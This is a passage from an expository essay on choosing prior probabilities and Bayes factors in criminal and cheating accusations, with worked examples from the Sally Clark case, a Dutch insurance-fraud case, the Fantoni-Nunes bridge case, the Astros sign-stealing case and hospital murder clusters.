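The candidate belongs to all three groups, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one. A narrower class resembles the accused more closely but contains fewer cases, and this conflict is the core of the reference-class problem. If we combine the groups and look only at people who were retaking the paper in the back rows, there may have been just 30, none of whom copied. Taken literally, that gives a prior of zero, which no evidence could change.

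The philosopher James Franklin proposes defining the reference class by every feature that correlates with guilt, as long as the estimate remains reliable. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, objects that the choice of class would still depend on which features someone happened to record. Günther adds that an ideal reference class might put the probability of guilt above the conviction threshold before anyone had presented evidence. Abrams (2025), in *Reasonable doubt and reasonable priors*, discusses a standard example of this, in which 9,999 of the 10,000 people at a show got in without paying. The base rate makes any one spectator 99.99% likely to be guilty, yet few people would accept a conviction on that basis.

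In criminal cases, the class is often a population. Dahlman and Kolflaath (2024), in *Presumed Prior, Contextual Prior, and Bizarre Consequences*, imagine a Dutch suspect whose DNA matches a crime stain with a Bayes factor of 350 million. If the prior is one over the population of the Netherlands (17 million), the suspect is 95% likely to be the source. Using the population of Europe (740 million) lowers that to 32%, and using the world's (8 billion) lowers it to about 4%.

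A panel can tolerate uncertainty about whether the prior is 0.12 or 0.13, but not uncertainty as large as the differences between rows of the examination table. Günther gives an example in which changing the prior from 0.13 to 0.12 lowers the posterior from 0.91 to 0.84, which reverses the verdict if the threshold is 0.9. But the calculation keeps the overall probability of the evidence at 0.1 for both priors, and that probability should fall when guilt becomes less likely. If the Bayes factor is held fixed instead, the posterior falls only to 0.902 and the verdict stands.

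A statistic may also measure something other than the probability a prior requires. Bozza and colleagues imagine a district where local residents commit 80% of the burglaries, and warn that 0.8 doesn't automatically become the prior for a new suspect, who might have been arrested at the railway station. Even for a local suspect, 0.8 would be the wrong prior, because it is the probability that a burglar is local. The prior has to be the probability that this local person is the burglar, which will be tiny if the district has thousands of residents.

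Priors taken from different sources can also contradict each other. Meester (2019), in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, points out that the probability for a whole population must lie between the probabilities for the two groups that make it up. A chess federation can't consistently believe that 2% of its titled players cheat, 3% of its untitled players cheat, and 1% of all its players cheat. This mistake is easy to make if the three figures come from different surveys.

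When no reference class fits, someone has to choose the prior by judgement. Former world champion Viswanathan Anand's figure of 1 in 10,000 for chess, discussed in a later section, is one such prior. Bozza and colleagues accept judgement in principle because they regard every probability as a statement of someone's knowledge. They suggest finding the number by comparison. For example, a judge who thinks guilt is as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 10 red balls and 90 white ones has a prior of 10%. The comparison helps the judge express a belief clearly, but it doesn't show whether the belief is well founded.

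### Counting the people who could have done it

If someone has certainly committed a crime, a court can count the possible culprits instead of looking up how common the crime is. Dennis Lindley proposed in 1977 that the prior should be 1/N, where N is the number of people who could have committed it. *A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings* works through a case with 100 possible offenders and a stain whose profile 1% of people share. If a suspect matches, the probability that the stain came from that suspect is:

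1 / (1 + 99 × 0.01) = 0.5025

The expected number of innocent matches among the 100 people is 99 × 0.01, or almost exactly one, so the suspect is about as likely to be innocent as guilty. With 10 possible offenders, the same match would give a 92% probability of guilt, and with 1,000 it would give 9%.

N is difficult to choose. *Defining the dreaded 'prior probability of guilt'* (2019), a blog post on later work, explains that the population of the world is too large because it includes many people who couldn't have been at the crime scene. It also rejects a prior of 50% as unfair to the defendant. In *The Opportunity Prior*, Fenton, Lagnado and colleagues (2017) offer a rule for deciding whom to count. They start with the crime scene, which they define as the area and period in which the crime certainly took place. If n people were there, each has a prior of 1/n. If nobody knows whether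 the suspect was there, they widen the area and period just far enough to include a place where the suspect certainly was, and count the N people inside.

Suppose a thief took a wallet in a shop that held 4 possible culprits. A witness saw the suspect two streets away ten minutes earlier, and 200 people were close enough to have reached the shop in time. The prior probability that the suspect was in the shop is 4/200, and the probability that the suspect is the thief, if they were there, is 1/4. The prior probability of guilt is the product, 1/200. The 4 cancels out, but it matters once there is evidence about where the suspect was. If a camera proves that the suspect was in the shop, the probability of guilt rises to 1/4.

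This method is more disciplined than picking a city or a country, and it uses facts that both sides can check. But it applies only when a crime has definitely taken place and one person committed it against one other person, as in a robbery. Most accusations of cheating don't meet that condition, because the dispute is about whether anyone cheated at all. Only one person can have chosen a chess player's moves, so n is 1, and careless use of the rule would give a prior probability of guilt of 1 before anyone had looked at a game. The correct prior is the probability that an offence occurred, multiplied by the probability that the accused committed it if it did occur. When there is only one possible culprit, the second probability is 1, so the prior is just the base rate. The same formula applies in a hospital if all the deaths might have been natural.

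The opportunity prior suits some cases of misconduct. If an exam paper disappears from a locked office, and one of the five people with keys must have taken it, acting alone, each has a prior of about 1 in 5.

### The same prior for everyone

Some scholars think that a prior in a criminal trial shouldn't come from facts about the world. Dahlman (2016), in *Prior Probability and the Presumption of Innocence*, argues that if the prior were purely factual, the decision to prosecute would count as evidence of guilt, which would violate the presumption of innocence. Van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Methods for Setting a Prior Probability of Guilt*, report that about 90% of Dutch court cases end in conviction. A judge who used 90% as the prior would need evidence with a Bayes factor of only 2.1 to reach a 95% probability of guilt.

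Dahlman also objects to 1/N, although he worked on the opportunity prior himself. N differs from case to case, so defendants don't start with equal priors, and a court rarely knows enough to settle its value. He proposes presuming that N is 100 in every trial, which gives every defendant a prior of 1%. The prosecution then needs a Bayes factor of 1,881 to reach a posterior of 95%. Dahlman and Kolflaath accept that this presumed prior is detached from what the fact-finder believes. They still call it the least problematic proposal so far, because the alternatives let each fact-finder decide whether the relevant area is a street, a borough or a county, so similar cases could end differently on the same evidence.

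The choice of 100 is arbitrary, however. Günther tries to avoid this by setting the prior at 1 − t, where t is the probability of guilt required for conviction. A more serious charge carries a heavier punishment, so it calls for a higher threshold and hence a lower prior. If convicting an innocent person is s times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is s/(s + 1), the prior odds are 1 to s and the posterior odds must exceed s to 1. The Bayes factor must therefore exceed s². Günther's illustrative scale sets s at 10 for murder, so the prior is about 9% and the Bayes factor must exceed 100.

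For shoplifting, the same scale makes s about 1.35. The prior is then 43%, and evidence could be enough to convict even if it were less than twice as probable under guilt as under innocence. Günther offers the scale only as a proof of concept, but any scale on which s is close to 1 for minor offences will have this result. Many sporting and academic penalties are minor by the standards of criminal law, so a disciplinary body that copied the method could convict on very weak evidence.

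### Three priors and a simulated theft

No one can check these proposals against real trials, because the truth is usually unknown. Van Leeuwen and colleagues built a simulation instead. In each of 1,000 runs, 200 computer-controlled agents moved around a grid with 8 shops, each with a camera, and one agent stole another's wallet. The program then assessed three suspects: the thief, an innocent agent picked at random, and the innocent agent nearest to the scene. There were three possible pieces of evidence against a suspect: holding the wallet at the end, appearing on camera at the scene, and being caught red-handed. The program counted a suspect as convicted when the probability of guilt exceeded 95%.

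With the opportunity prior, it convicted the thief in 489 runs, the bystander in 2 and the random agent in none. With a fixed prior of 1%, it convicted the thief in 13 runs and never convicted an innocent agent. With a prior of 1 in 200, based on the whole population, it convicted the thief about as rarely as with the fixed prior.

Only 13 thieves were convicted under the fixed prior because the usual evidence was too weak. With a 1% prior, it takes a Bayes factor of 1,881 to reach the 95% threshold. Holding the wallet had a Bayes factor of about 15, and appearing on camera had one of about 16. Together they come to roughly 230, which raises the probability of guilt only to 70%. Only thieves caught red-handed, 1.3% of all thieves, could therefore be convicted. With stronger evidence there would have been more convictions, so the simulation mainly shows that combining a low fixed prior with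 a 95% threshold is unworkable when the evidence is modest.

The opportunity prior was based on exact counts of the agents at the scene and those who could have reached it, which real investigators lack. Every conviction came from a run with at most 2 agents at the scene and fewer than 25 who could have reached it. An investigator who overlooked a few people would undercount and set the prior too high. Van Leeuwen and colleagues warn that such undercounts increase the risk of convicting the innocent. Every run also contained exactly one theft, so the results give no guidance about a chess player or a nurse when there may have been no offence. Only the fixed prior could have been used unchanged in that situation.

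### Does the presumption of innocence fix a prior?

Dahlman and Günther both treat the presumption of innocence as an instruction about where the probability of guilt should start. The philosopher Larry Laudan (2013), in *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior*, argues that this is a mistake, because the presumption settles who has to prove what and leaves the prior open. A jury that acquits has decided that the prosecution didn't prove its case, not that the defendant is innocent. Laudan suggests that after an acquittal, defence lawyers should announce that there is at least a 5–10% chance that their client didn't do it.

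Meester and Stevens (2024), in *Bayesian reasoning and the prior in court*, also separate the two, but they insist that a fact-finder needs a prior, because a Bayes factor alone can't justify a decision. They reject attempts to express the prior as a number, which they say generally fail. Meester had earlier illustrated why with the example of two people in a car that caused an accident, where there is no information about which of them was driving. Someone might have little belief that the first was driving and equally little that the second was, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1, so each would have to be 50%. Meester uses numbers in casework only when they are well founded and relevant.

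This caution is reasonable for exact figures, but a panel that can't name its prior may still be sure that the prior is above the break-even value. If the panel can't say that, it has no basis for claiming that the evidence is strong enough.

Meester and Stevens argue against the presumed prior with an example that Dahlman and Kolflaath quote. A partial DNA profile matches a suspect with a Bayes factor of 2,000. The suspect claims to have been at home alone and has no alibi. With a prior of 1%, the probability of guilt is 95.3%. But almost 9,000 people in the Netherlands would match equally well, and many of them have no alibi either. Meester and Stevens ask whether a court should convict them all. They add that the priors of all these people add up to far more than 100%, so they are no longer probabilities.

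In reply, Dahlman and Kolflaath argue that a prior based on the Dutch population has the same defect. It gives each matching person a probability of about 0.012%, and they calculate that the probabilities for 9,000 such people add up to 106%. The excess comes only from rounding up the number of matching people, which is 17 million divided by 2,000, or 8,500. With 8,500 people, the total is 100%.

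Their second example doesn't depend on rounding. With a Bayes factor of 350 million, the Dutch suspect has a 95% probability of being the culprit on the Dutch prior. About one person elsewhere in Europe should also match, with a probability of 32% on the European prior, and the two probabilities add up to 127%. The Dutch prior is too high because it assumes the culprit must be Dutch. An analyst can avoid this by using one population for both suspects, or by multiplying 1 in 17 million by the probability that the culprit is Dutch. The example shows the danger of choosing populations carelessly, but it doesn't show that every contextual prior is only as good as the presumed one.

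Dahlman and Kolflaath offer a better defence, arguing that nobody should add up probabilities from different trials. They imagine a crime in a locked room that either X or Y must have committed. The law presumes X innocent at X's trial and Y innocent at Y's trial. Combining the two presumptions would imply that neither did it, which is absurd, so each presumption must hold only within its own trial. They conclude that a presumed prior is a legal protection for one defendant and is not meant to describe a whole population.

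That may be acceptable for a court that tries one person for one crime, but it is much harder to accept for an organisation that screens thousands of people. If the examiners gave each of their 10,000 candidates a presumed prior of 1%, a flag would raise it to 95.3%, which would put all 12 flagged candidates over a 95% threshold. The examiners would expect 11 or 12 of them to be copiers, but only 8 are. Because the examiners have to answer for all 12 decisions, they can't treat each case as if it were the only one. Four of those decisions would punish honest candidates.

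Abrams raises a different objection to artificially low priors. Because beliefs are connected, a juror who lowers the probability of guilt must also adjust every related belief, and ends up in a state of mind that no actual juror has. Abrams would let jurors keep their own priors, but guilt would be proved beyond reasonable doubt only if the evidence left no reasonable doubt under any reasonable prior. The flagged candidate who was retaking the paper in the back rows would not be punished under this rule, because someone could reasonably start from a prior of 1 in 2,500 and reach a posterior of 44%.

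The rule depends heavily on which priors are reasonable, and prevalence data can at least exclude some of them. In accounting, 15% might be a reasonable base rate for misconduct in a company-year, but 0.1% would be too low, because the SEC has already caught misconduct in five times that share of company-years.

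## How the wording of the hypotheses divides rarity between prior and Bayes factor

Whether a prior is reasonable depends on the exact hypothesis, and an accuser can word the same accusation in several ways. Rewording it can lower the prior a millionfold and raise the Bayes factor a millionfold, so a reader needs both numbers to judge how strong the case is.

### Two analyses of the Sally Clark case

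Sally Clark was an English mother whose first son died suddenly in December 1996, aged two and a half months, and whose second son died in January 1998, aged two months. Prosecutors charged her with murdering both, and she said they had died of natural causes. A paediatrician put the chance of one unexplained natural death in a family like hers at about 1 in 8,500, and squared that figure to get about 1 in 73 million for two. The jury convicted her and her first appeal failed. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, after learning that the defence had never seen the results of bacteriological tests on the second boy.

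The multiplication was wrong because it treated the two deaths as independent, although brothers share genes and a home. The statistician Philip Dawid made this point in an expert report for the appeal and showed why even a correct figure would not be the probability that Clark was innocent. Mackor and Prakken, in *On Reporting Likelihood Ratio’s of Exhaustive and Non-Exhaustive Hypotheses about Rare Events*, retell his analysis with illustrative chances of 1 in 850,000 for two unexplained natural deaths and 1 in 1.7 million for a mother killing two babies. They don't claim that the resulting probability of guilt is well founded.

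In one of Dawid's two versions of the comparison, the guilt hypothesis is that Clark killed both her sons and the innocence hypothesis is that she did not. This innocence hypothesis covers almost every family, including all those whose babies survive, so two deaths are very improbable under it. They are certain under guilt, and the resulting Bayes factor is 850,000.

Under the other wording, the innocence hypothesis is that both boys died of unexplained natural causes. Both hypotheses now include the deaths, so the deaths are certain under either and the Bayes factor is 1. The rarity of two natural deaths is now included in the prior odds, which compare 1 in 1.7 million with 1 in 850,000.

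| Innocence hypothesis | Prior odds of guilt | Bayes factor | Posterior odds of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark did not kill both sons | about 1 to 1.7 million | 850,000 | 1 to 2 |
| Both sons died of unexplained natural causes | 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 to 2 |

The probability of guilt is one third under either wording. Among 1.7 million such families, we would expect one double murder and two natural double deaths, and Clark's family is one of those three.

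A jury that heard only the Bayes factor of 850,000 might well think the case proved, which would be the prosecutor's fallacy. Mackor and Prakken therefore prefer to put both rarities in the prior odds, where the fact-finder has to compare them. But a Bayes factor of 1 can mislead too, because it suggests that the deaths are no evidence, when they raised the probability of guilt from 1 in 1.7 million to one third. Mackor and Prakken offer their preference as a hypothesis, and Mackor leads a project to test it experimentally.

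### Adding detail to the guilt hypothesis

In the Clark example, the innocence hypothesis became more specific. Accusers more often add detail to the guilt hypothesis, which raises the Bayes factor and lowers the prior.

Suppose that copiers in the examination hall always copy 5 of the 20 answers on a paper, and are equally likely to choose any of the 15,504 possible sets of 5. An examiner who finds that two scripts match on questions 2, 5, 9, 14 and 17 could accuse a candidate of copying, or of copying those five answers in particular. Matches on exactly those five are certain if the candidate copied those answers, but have a probability of 1 in 15,504 if we assume only that the candidate copied. The detailed accusation therefore has a Bayes factor 15,504 times higher than the general one. Its prior is 15,504 times lower, because a copier was equally likely to choose any other set, so the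 two accusations have the same posterior odds.

In symbols, let D be the added detail. If guilt could not have produced the evidence without D, then:

P(G and D) × P(E | G and D) = P(G) × P(E | G)

If guilt could have produced the same evidence without D, the left side is smaller, so the detailed accusation is less probable than the general one. "The candidate copied these five answers with the neighbour's consent" can't be more probable than "the candidate copied these five answers", however well it fits the evidence.

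### The couple with 56 collisions

A Dutch couple had 56 collisions in car parks in 74 months. Prosecutors charged them with insurance fraud, alleging that they had caused the collisions deliberately. The couple replied that they were poor drivers. An expert from the Netherlands Forensic Institute compared two hypotheses, which Mackor and Prakken quote. The guilt hypothesis was that the couple had a normal risk of accidental collisions, but many of their collisions had a systematic, non-accidental cause. The innocence hypothesis was that the couple had an extremely high risk of accidents and all the collisions were accidental. The expert reported a Bayes factor of more than 1 million.

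To get that result, the expert used insurers' claims data to put the probability of 56 collisions under innocence at less than 1 in a million. The probability under guilt was 0.91, which is the probability that normal drivers have no accidental collisions in 74 months. This can also be the probability of 56 collisions under guilt only if the guilt hypothesis already includes 56 deliberate collisions, because the total is then exactly 56 when there are no accidents to add.

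Mackor and Prakken accept the mathematics but call the presentation highly misleading, because the expert's report never stated this assumption. The report did warn that the Bayes factor had to be combined with prior odds. But very few people stage 56 collisions in 74 months, even among those who stage some, and judges who did not know about the assumption could not have known how far to lower the prior odds.

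A vaguer guilt hypothesis would have given a much smaller Bayes factor. Suppose the hypothesis were only that the couple staged between 1 and 100 collisions, with every number equally probable. The probability of 56 collisions under guilt would then be about 1 in 100. If the probability under innocence is 1 in a million, the Bayes factor would be about 10,000 instead of 910,000. The prior would be about 100 times higher, because the hypothesis would cover anyone who stages up to 100 collisions.

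The defence could have used the same device. If accidents follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, a 0.91 probability of no accidents implies an average of about one every 65 years. An expert for the couple might have proposed that they had accidents nearly 600 times as often, averaging 56 in 74 months. The probability that such drivers would have exactly 56 accidents in that time is about 5%, which would reduce the Bayes factor for guilt to about 17. That figure would be just as misleading as the prosecution's, because hardly anyone drives that badly.

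The trial court convicted the couple, relying partly on the expert's report and partly on an insurers' study from another case, about a driver with 15 collisions in nine years. The study had called such a run of coincidences extremely improbable and concluded, "The accidents must therefore be due to other causes than coincidence." This inference is the prosecutor's fallacy, and Mackor and Prakken infer that the court committed it too.

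They don't conclude that the verdict was wrong, because witnesses had also described a consistent method. Stichting VBV's *Stel betrokken bij 80 aanrijdingen int bijna 2 ton verzekeringsgeld*, a page from a Dutch insurers' foundation, covers what appears to be the same case, although its counts differ. Witnesses said the couple drove up at speed as other drivers were reversing out of parking spaces in busy car parks. The other driver was liable every time. Poor driving would explain a large number of collisions, but poor drivers should be at fault in some of them. The defence argued that there were no independent witnesses or camera footage.

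An appeal court also convicted the couple. It did not cite the insurers' study, and its judgment gives no sign of the same fallacy. The couple then appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which had not ruled when Mackor and Prakken published their paper in February 2026.

### Possibilities that neither hypothesis covers

Mackor and Prakken also object that the expert's hypotheses were not exhaustive. The hypotheses leave out, for example, the possibility that the couple had a normal accident risk and all 56 collisions were accidental. A court therefore can't convert the posterior odds of these hypotheses into a probability of guilt.

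This omission is harmless, although the complaint is fair in principle. On the Poisson model, the probability that normal drivers would have 56 accidental collisions is about 1 in 10¹³², so the possibility can't affect the answer however common normal drivers are. An omitted hypothesis matters only if its prior multiplied by the probability of the evidence under it is comparable with the same product for the other hypotheses. A more serious omission is the possibility that the couple drove badly and also staged some of their collisions. They would then be guilty of fraud, but the expert's guilt hypothesis excludes this case because it assumes a normal accident risk.

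The hypotheses about Clark were not exhaustive either. One boy might have died naturally and the other not, or someone else might have killed them. Mackor and Prakken think an analyst may still treat such a pair as exhaustive when no evidence supports another explanation, provided everyone understands that new evidence could overturn that assumption. The bacteriological results raised the possibility of an infection. If double deaths involving a missed infection were as common as unexplained double deaths, there would be four natural double deaths for every double murder, and the illustrative probability of guilt would fall from one third to one fifth.

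Defining innocence as "not guilty" ensures that the two hypotheses cover every possibility, but it makes the Bayes factor harder to calculate. "The couple did not commit fraud" includes good drivers, bad drivers and people who hardly drive, so an expert would have to average the probability of 56 collisions over all of them.

Even when the hypotheses are not exhaustive, the posterior odds set an upper limit on the probability of guilt, although Mackor and Prakken say that such hypotheses allow no conclusion about the posterior probability. If guilt is twice as probable as one innocent explanation, its probability is at most two thirds, because any further possibility lowers the probability of both, as the copied neighbours did in the examination hall. A low upper limit is useful to a defendant, but an upper limit can't justify a conviction.

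Mackor and Prakken make three recommendations to experts:

- When the evidence is a rare event, both hypotheses should include it, so that the prior odds show how rare each explanation is. Experts should also say what they can about those odds.
- An expert who instead uses a guilt hypothesis whose assumptions raise the Bayes factor and lower the prior must say so very explicitly.
- Experts should not report on hypotheses that nobody can reasonably treat as exhaustive. If new evidence could show that a pair is not exhaustive, the expert should explain what would follow.

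In the collision case, the first recommendation means asking whether more couples stage 56 collisions or have 56 by accident. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 couple in 1,000 has the extremely high accident risk the expert described. Fewer than 1 couple in a billion would then have both that risk and 56 accidental collisions. If that were the only innocent explanation, the probability of guilt would reach 95% if at least 19 couples in a billion, or about 1 in 53 million, staged 56. Judges can discuss whether that many couples do so much more easily than they can discuss a ratio of a million, and the answer may well favour the prosecution.

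Bozza and colleagues, like Cuellar, would leave the prior to the court, so they would object to experts discussing it. Mackor and Prakken answer that the boundary between the prior and the Bayes factor is arbitrary. The same figure of 1 in 850,000 belongs to the Bayes factor in one analysis of the Clark case and to the prior odds in the other, so an expert who is competent to state it in one analysis is competent to do so in the other. This argument is convincing for the rarity of coincidence but less so for the rarity of the crime, because a paediatrician may know how often babies die naturally without knowing how often mothers kill them. Mackor and Prakken only conjecture that experts will sometimes know both.

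### A code found in the data

Bridge is a card game between two pairs, in which partners can't see each other's hands for most of the play. A player from the defending pair plays the first card of each deal, called the opening lead. Defenders may signal through their choice of card, using agreements they disclose to their opponents, but not through the way they place it on the table.

In 2015 the professional pair Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes were accused of signalling by the orientation of their leads. The Court of Arbitration for Sport later upheld their appeal against the resulting bans. The accusation began when Maaijke Mevius, a Dutch amateur who had studied videos of the 2014 European championships, suggested that a vertical card showed an ace, king or queen in the suit led and that a horizontal card denied one. Kit Woolsey, a professional player, then found that a version of this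 code, with an extra rule for suits of one card, predicted 82 of 85 leads.

Boonstra and Meester (2025), in *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes*, compare the hypothesis that the pair used the code with the hypothesis that they placed their leads at random, whatever cards they held. They count 83 matches in 85 leads, 45 of which were horizontal. If the pair used the code, each lead matches it with some high probability p, which allows for mistakes. The probability of the observed sequence of orientations is then:

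P(E | code) = p⁸³ × (1 − p)²

If the placement was random, each lead is horizontal with a fixed but unknown probability q. Boonstra and Meester treat every value of q as equally probable and average over them:

P(E | random) = ∫ q⁴⁵ (1 − q)⁴⁰ dq, from q = 0 to q = 1

With p at 0.9, the probability is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ under the code and about 4.0 × 10⁻²⁷ under random placement. Dividing them gives a Bayes factor of 4.0 × 10²⁰, but the March 2025 version of the paper prints 4 × 10¹⁹. The calculation probably used Woolsey's count of 82 matches, which gives 4.4 × 10¹⁹.

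The choice of p can matter more than this discrepancy. The Bayes factor is about 15 million at p = 0.6 and peaks at about 2 × 10²² when p is 83/85, or about 0.976. Boonstra and Meester write that a higher p will give an even higher Bayes factor, but this is true only up to that peak. At p = 1 the Bayes factor is zero, because a pair that never makes mistakes can't produce two mismatches.

The players' experts objected that the accusers had found the code in the same leads they used to confirm it. One of them, Miguel Angel Canela, argued that data always confirm a hypothesis taken from them. To show this, he presented a rival code in which a card is vertical if the suit contains an ace and a 4, or a king, or five cards without a jack, or if Nunes leads from a suit of one card.

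Suppose a pair chooses the orientation of each of 85 leads by tossing a coin. Whichever of the 2⁸⁵ possible sequences results, an accuser can invent a code that fits it perfectly. That code has a Bayes factor of 2⁸⁵, or about 4 × 10²⁵. But the accuser would have invented a different code for any other sequence. If all 2⁸⁵ codes are equally probable beforehand, each gets only 1/2⁸⁵ of the prior probability of cheating. This cancels the Bayes factor exactly, so the perfect fit is no evidence of cheating.

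Boonstra and Meester apply the same remedy to the real code. Let ψ be the prior probability that the pair cheated through the orientation of their leads, and let M be the number of codes they might sensibly have used. If a cheating pair would use the alleged code with a probability of at least 1/M, then the posterior odds of the code against random placement are at least:

(B / M) × ψ / (1 − ψ)

M is much smaller than 2⁸⁵ because a code has to be useful and easy to apply at the table. Boonstra and Meester reject a code that shows who holds the two of clubs, since that card rarely matters. They also reject one whose meaning changes between odd and even board numbers, because a cheating pair could benefit as much from a simpler code. They leave the values of M and ψ to the fact-finder.

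If M is a million and ψ is 1 in 10,000, the posterior odds are 40 billion to 1 with the recalculated Bayes factor and 4 billion to 1 with the printed one, so the tenfold discrepancy makes no practical difference. It could change a decision at a 95% threshold only if ψ/M were between about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁸ and 1 in 2 × 10¹⁹.

Greg Lawler, an expert for the European Bridge League, had made a similar allowance using p-values. He calculated that the probability that random leads would match a given code this well was below 10⁻¹⁴. Even if the accusers had tried a million codes, the chance that any of them would fit so well was below 10⁻⁸. Multiplying the p-value by a million corrects for the same search as dividing the prior by a million.

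The correction works only if the accuser accounts for every kind of pattern they looked for. Bridge players could also signal with sounds, gestures or pauses. An accuser who checked all of these before settling on card orientation has to reflect that wider search in ψ, which covers only cheating by orientation. Accusers who pick out an extreme winning streak have a similar problem, as in the accusation against the chess player Hikaru Nakamura, which a later section discusses.

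ψ can also incorporate some of the evidence. The pair placed some leads vertically and others horizontally. Boonstra and Meester treat this as background, although legally it was part of the evidence. ψ should therefore describe a pair already known to vary the orientation of their leads, and may be higher than for bridge players in general.

Testing the code on leads that played no part in its discovery is a more direct answer to Canela. The league did this with the seven matches Mevius had not used. After it excluded four leads, all 27 vertical leads came from suits with a top honour and none of the 32 horizontal ones did. Boonstra and Meester's formula gives these 59 leads a Bayes factor of about 6 × 10¹⁵. Dividing that by a million, to allow for a million possible codes, still leaves about 6 billion.

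### What the Court of Arbitration for Sport decided

The league had banned Fantoni and Nunes for five years as individuals and for life as a pair. In *Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League* (2018), a Court of Arbitration for Sport panel set that decision aside. A majority ruled that the league had not proved its case to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction", a standard between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The award adds that this does not mean the players are innocent of any wrongdoing, and the European Bridge League's *CAS Judgement released on Fantoni-Nunes appeal* (2018) quotes that passage. According to the bridge news site Neapolitan Club, the league decided not to challenge the award, and an appeal tribunal of the Italian federation acquitted the two players in July 2018.

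The majority doubted that the alleged code existed, at least in the form the league described. Eight of the 112 leads contradicted it. At least 15 cards lay at an arguably diagonal angle, which would have misled a partner. A bridge expert for the players had found hands in which the code was useless and others in which the players acted against it. The code also seemed to conflict with the pair's permitted signalling system, which counted the jack as an honour. The majority did not trust the statistics because the league's experts had forced diagonal cards into one of the two categories or left them out. It rejected the test on new matches for similar reasons, and because the videos of an additional tournament were poor.

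We can use Boonstra and Meester's model to measure how much some of these objections matter. The 8 contradictions make little difference, because the Bayes factor is still about 2 × 10²¹ with 104 matches in 112 leads and p at 0.9. The diagonal cards matter more. If we count all 15 as failures in addition to the 8, leaving 89 matches, and keep the number of horizontal leads the same, the Bayes factor is about 9 million with p at 0.9, or 2 billion with p at 0.8. If we also accept Lawler's generous allowance of a million codes, the higher figure falls to about 2,000. The probability of the code, as against random placement, is then 95% for a reader whose ψ is 1 in 100 but only 17% for one whose ψ is 1 in 10,000. Boonstra and Meester write that the evidence will probably convince anyone whose prior isn't zero, but that depends on how one counts the diagonal cards.

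Even a huge Bayes factor would compare the code only with random placement. Boonstra and Meester point out that their two hypotheses are not complements. Neither covers an innocent habit that somehow followed the cards, or a different code. The league complained that the players had offered no alternative explanation. The majority replied that the league had not reliably shown the placement to be non-random in the first place.

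The possibility of a different code mattered to the majority because the league had accused the pair of using this one. Two of the league's own experts had conceded that they might be seeing only part of a code. The majority was unwilling to punish the players for a partial code when the true one, if there was one, might be completely different. A panel asked whether a pair exchanged information by some code can add up the probabilities of all the possible codes. If it has to find one particular code proved, it can count only that code's probability, which can't be higher than the total. An accuser who makes the charge more specific to fit the evidence better therefore also has more to prove.

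### The Houston Astros

Boonstra and Meester apply the same method to baseball. Major League Baseball's investigators found that Houston Astros players had used a camera to read the opposing catcher's hand signals and banged a trash can to tell the batter which pitch was coming. The investigators had 68 witnesses, so the case never depended on statistics. A fan, Tony Adams, logged the bangs during more than 8,200 pitches from the team's 2017 home games.

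Boonstra and Meester test a code in which a bang means any pitch other than a fastball and silence means a fastball. In two games against the New York Yankees, 201 of 267 pitches fitted this code, and there were 85 bangs. Early in the season, bangs had averaged only 0.015 per pitch, so Boonstra and Meester assume that the rate without cheating would be at most 0.1. With p at 0.8, they report a Bayes factor of 3.4 × 10³⁰. This is ten times too high because their integral omits the density of the uniform distribution between 0 and 0.1, which is 10.

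The corrected figure of 3.4 × 10²⁹ depends mostly on the limit of 0.1 on the innocent rate. If that rate could be anything from 0 to 1, as in the bridge model, the Bayes factor would be about 1.2 × 10⁸. The match between bangs and pitches is strong evidence by itself, but the remaining factor of about 3 × 10²¹ comes from assuming that innocent crowds and players rarely make such noises. If a group of fans had started bringing drums to the stadium that summer, that assumption would have been wrong, and only the smaller Bayes factor would have applied.

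## How suspicion and investigation distort the evidence

In the bridge case, the accusers refined the code using the same leads they then used to support it. Investigators can similarly suspect someone because of an extreme record and then use that record as evidence. How a person came under suspicion affects the prior, because an anomaly may be the only thing against them. It also affects the Bayes factor, because investigators decide which events to count when they already have a suspect.

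Both effects are clearest when a nurse or doctor is suspected of killing patients, the subject of Green and colleagues' 2022 report for the Royal Statistical Society.

### Was there a crime at all?

In most murder trials, everyone agrees that someone was murdered and the dispute is about who did it. After a run of hospital deaths, it may also be uncertain whether anyone killed a patient at all. Richard Gill, who helped to write the report, makes the same contrast in Leiden University's *‘In a normal murder case, you actually have a body’* (2023). He warns that investigators who have only an unusual run of deaths may assume that someone is killing patients, and then look mainly for evidence that fits.

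Forgetting the first level makes the prior far too high. Suppose a ward has 20 nurses. If we know that one of them murdered a patient, each has a prior probability of guilt of 1 in 20. If only 1 ward in 10,000 employs a murderer, that prior is 1 in 200,000. Green and colleagues put it lower, at around one in millions, because the world has many millions of healthcare workers and perhaps a dozen documented cases a year. With a prior that low, even a cluster a million times more probable under murder than under chance might be a coincidence.

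Further evidence can quickly change the strength of a case. Other practitioners noticed an unusually high death rate among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor. A first police investigation in 1998 found too little evidence for charges. Police then learned that someone had altered patients' wills in Shipman's favour, and found signs of lethal doses of sedatives and falsified medical records. A jury convicted him of 15 murders in 2000.

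A search that finds nothing is also evidence. Suppose a thorough investigation would turn up something of this kind against 80% of killers and 5% of innocent suspects. Finding it multiplies the odds of guilt by 16, and finding nothing divides them by almost 5.

### The lottery comparison

A California couple once won two lotteries on the same day, which by one estimate had a probability of 1 in 26 trillion. Green and colleagues point out that nobody took this as proof that the lottery was fixed. People understand that millions play, so they aren't surprised when somebody has an improbable win. But when an improbable number of a nurse's patients die, they think only about that nurse and forget the millions of others who might have had the same bad luck.

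Suppose 100 million people do this kind of work, and 12 of them kill patients in any given year. If an innocent worker has a 1 in 10 million chance of having a particular kind of cluster of deaths in a year, about 10 innocent workers will have one each year. If all 12 killers also have such clusters, a worker with a cluster has a 12 in 22 chance of being a killer, or about 55%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, with prior odds of 12 to 100 million and a Bayes factor of 10 million.

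With this prior, the Bayes factor does not need to be reduced to account for picking one worker out of 100 million. The prior is already low because there are so many innocent workers, and reducing the Bayes factor too would count them twice.

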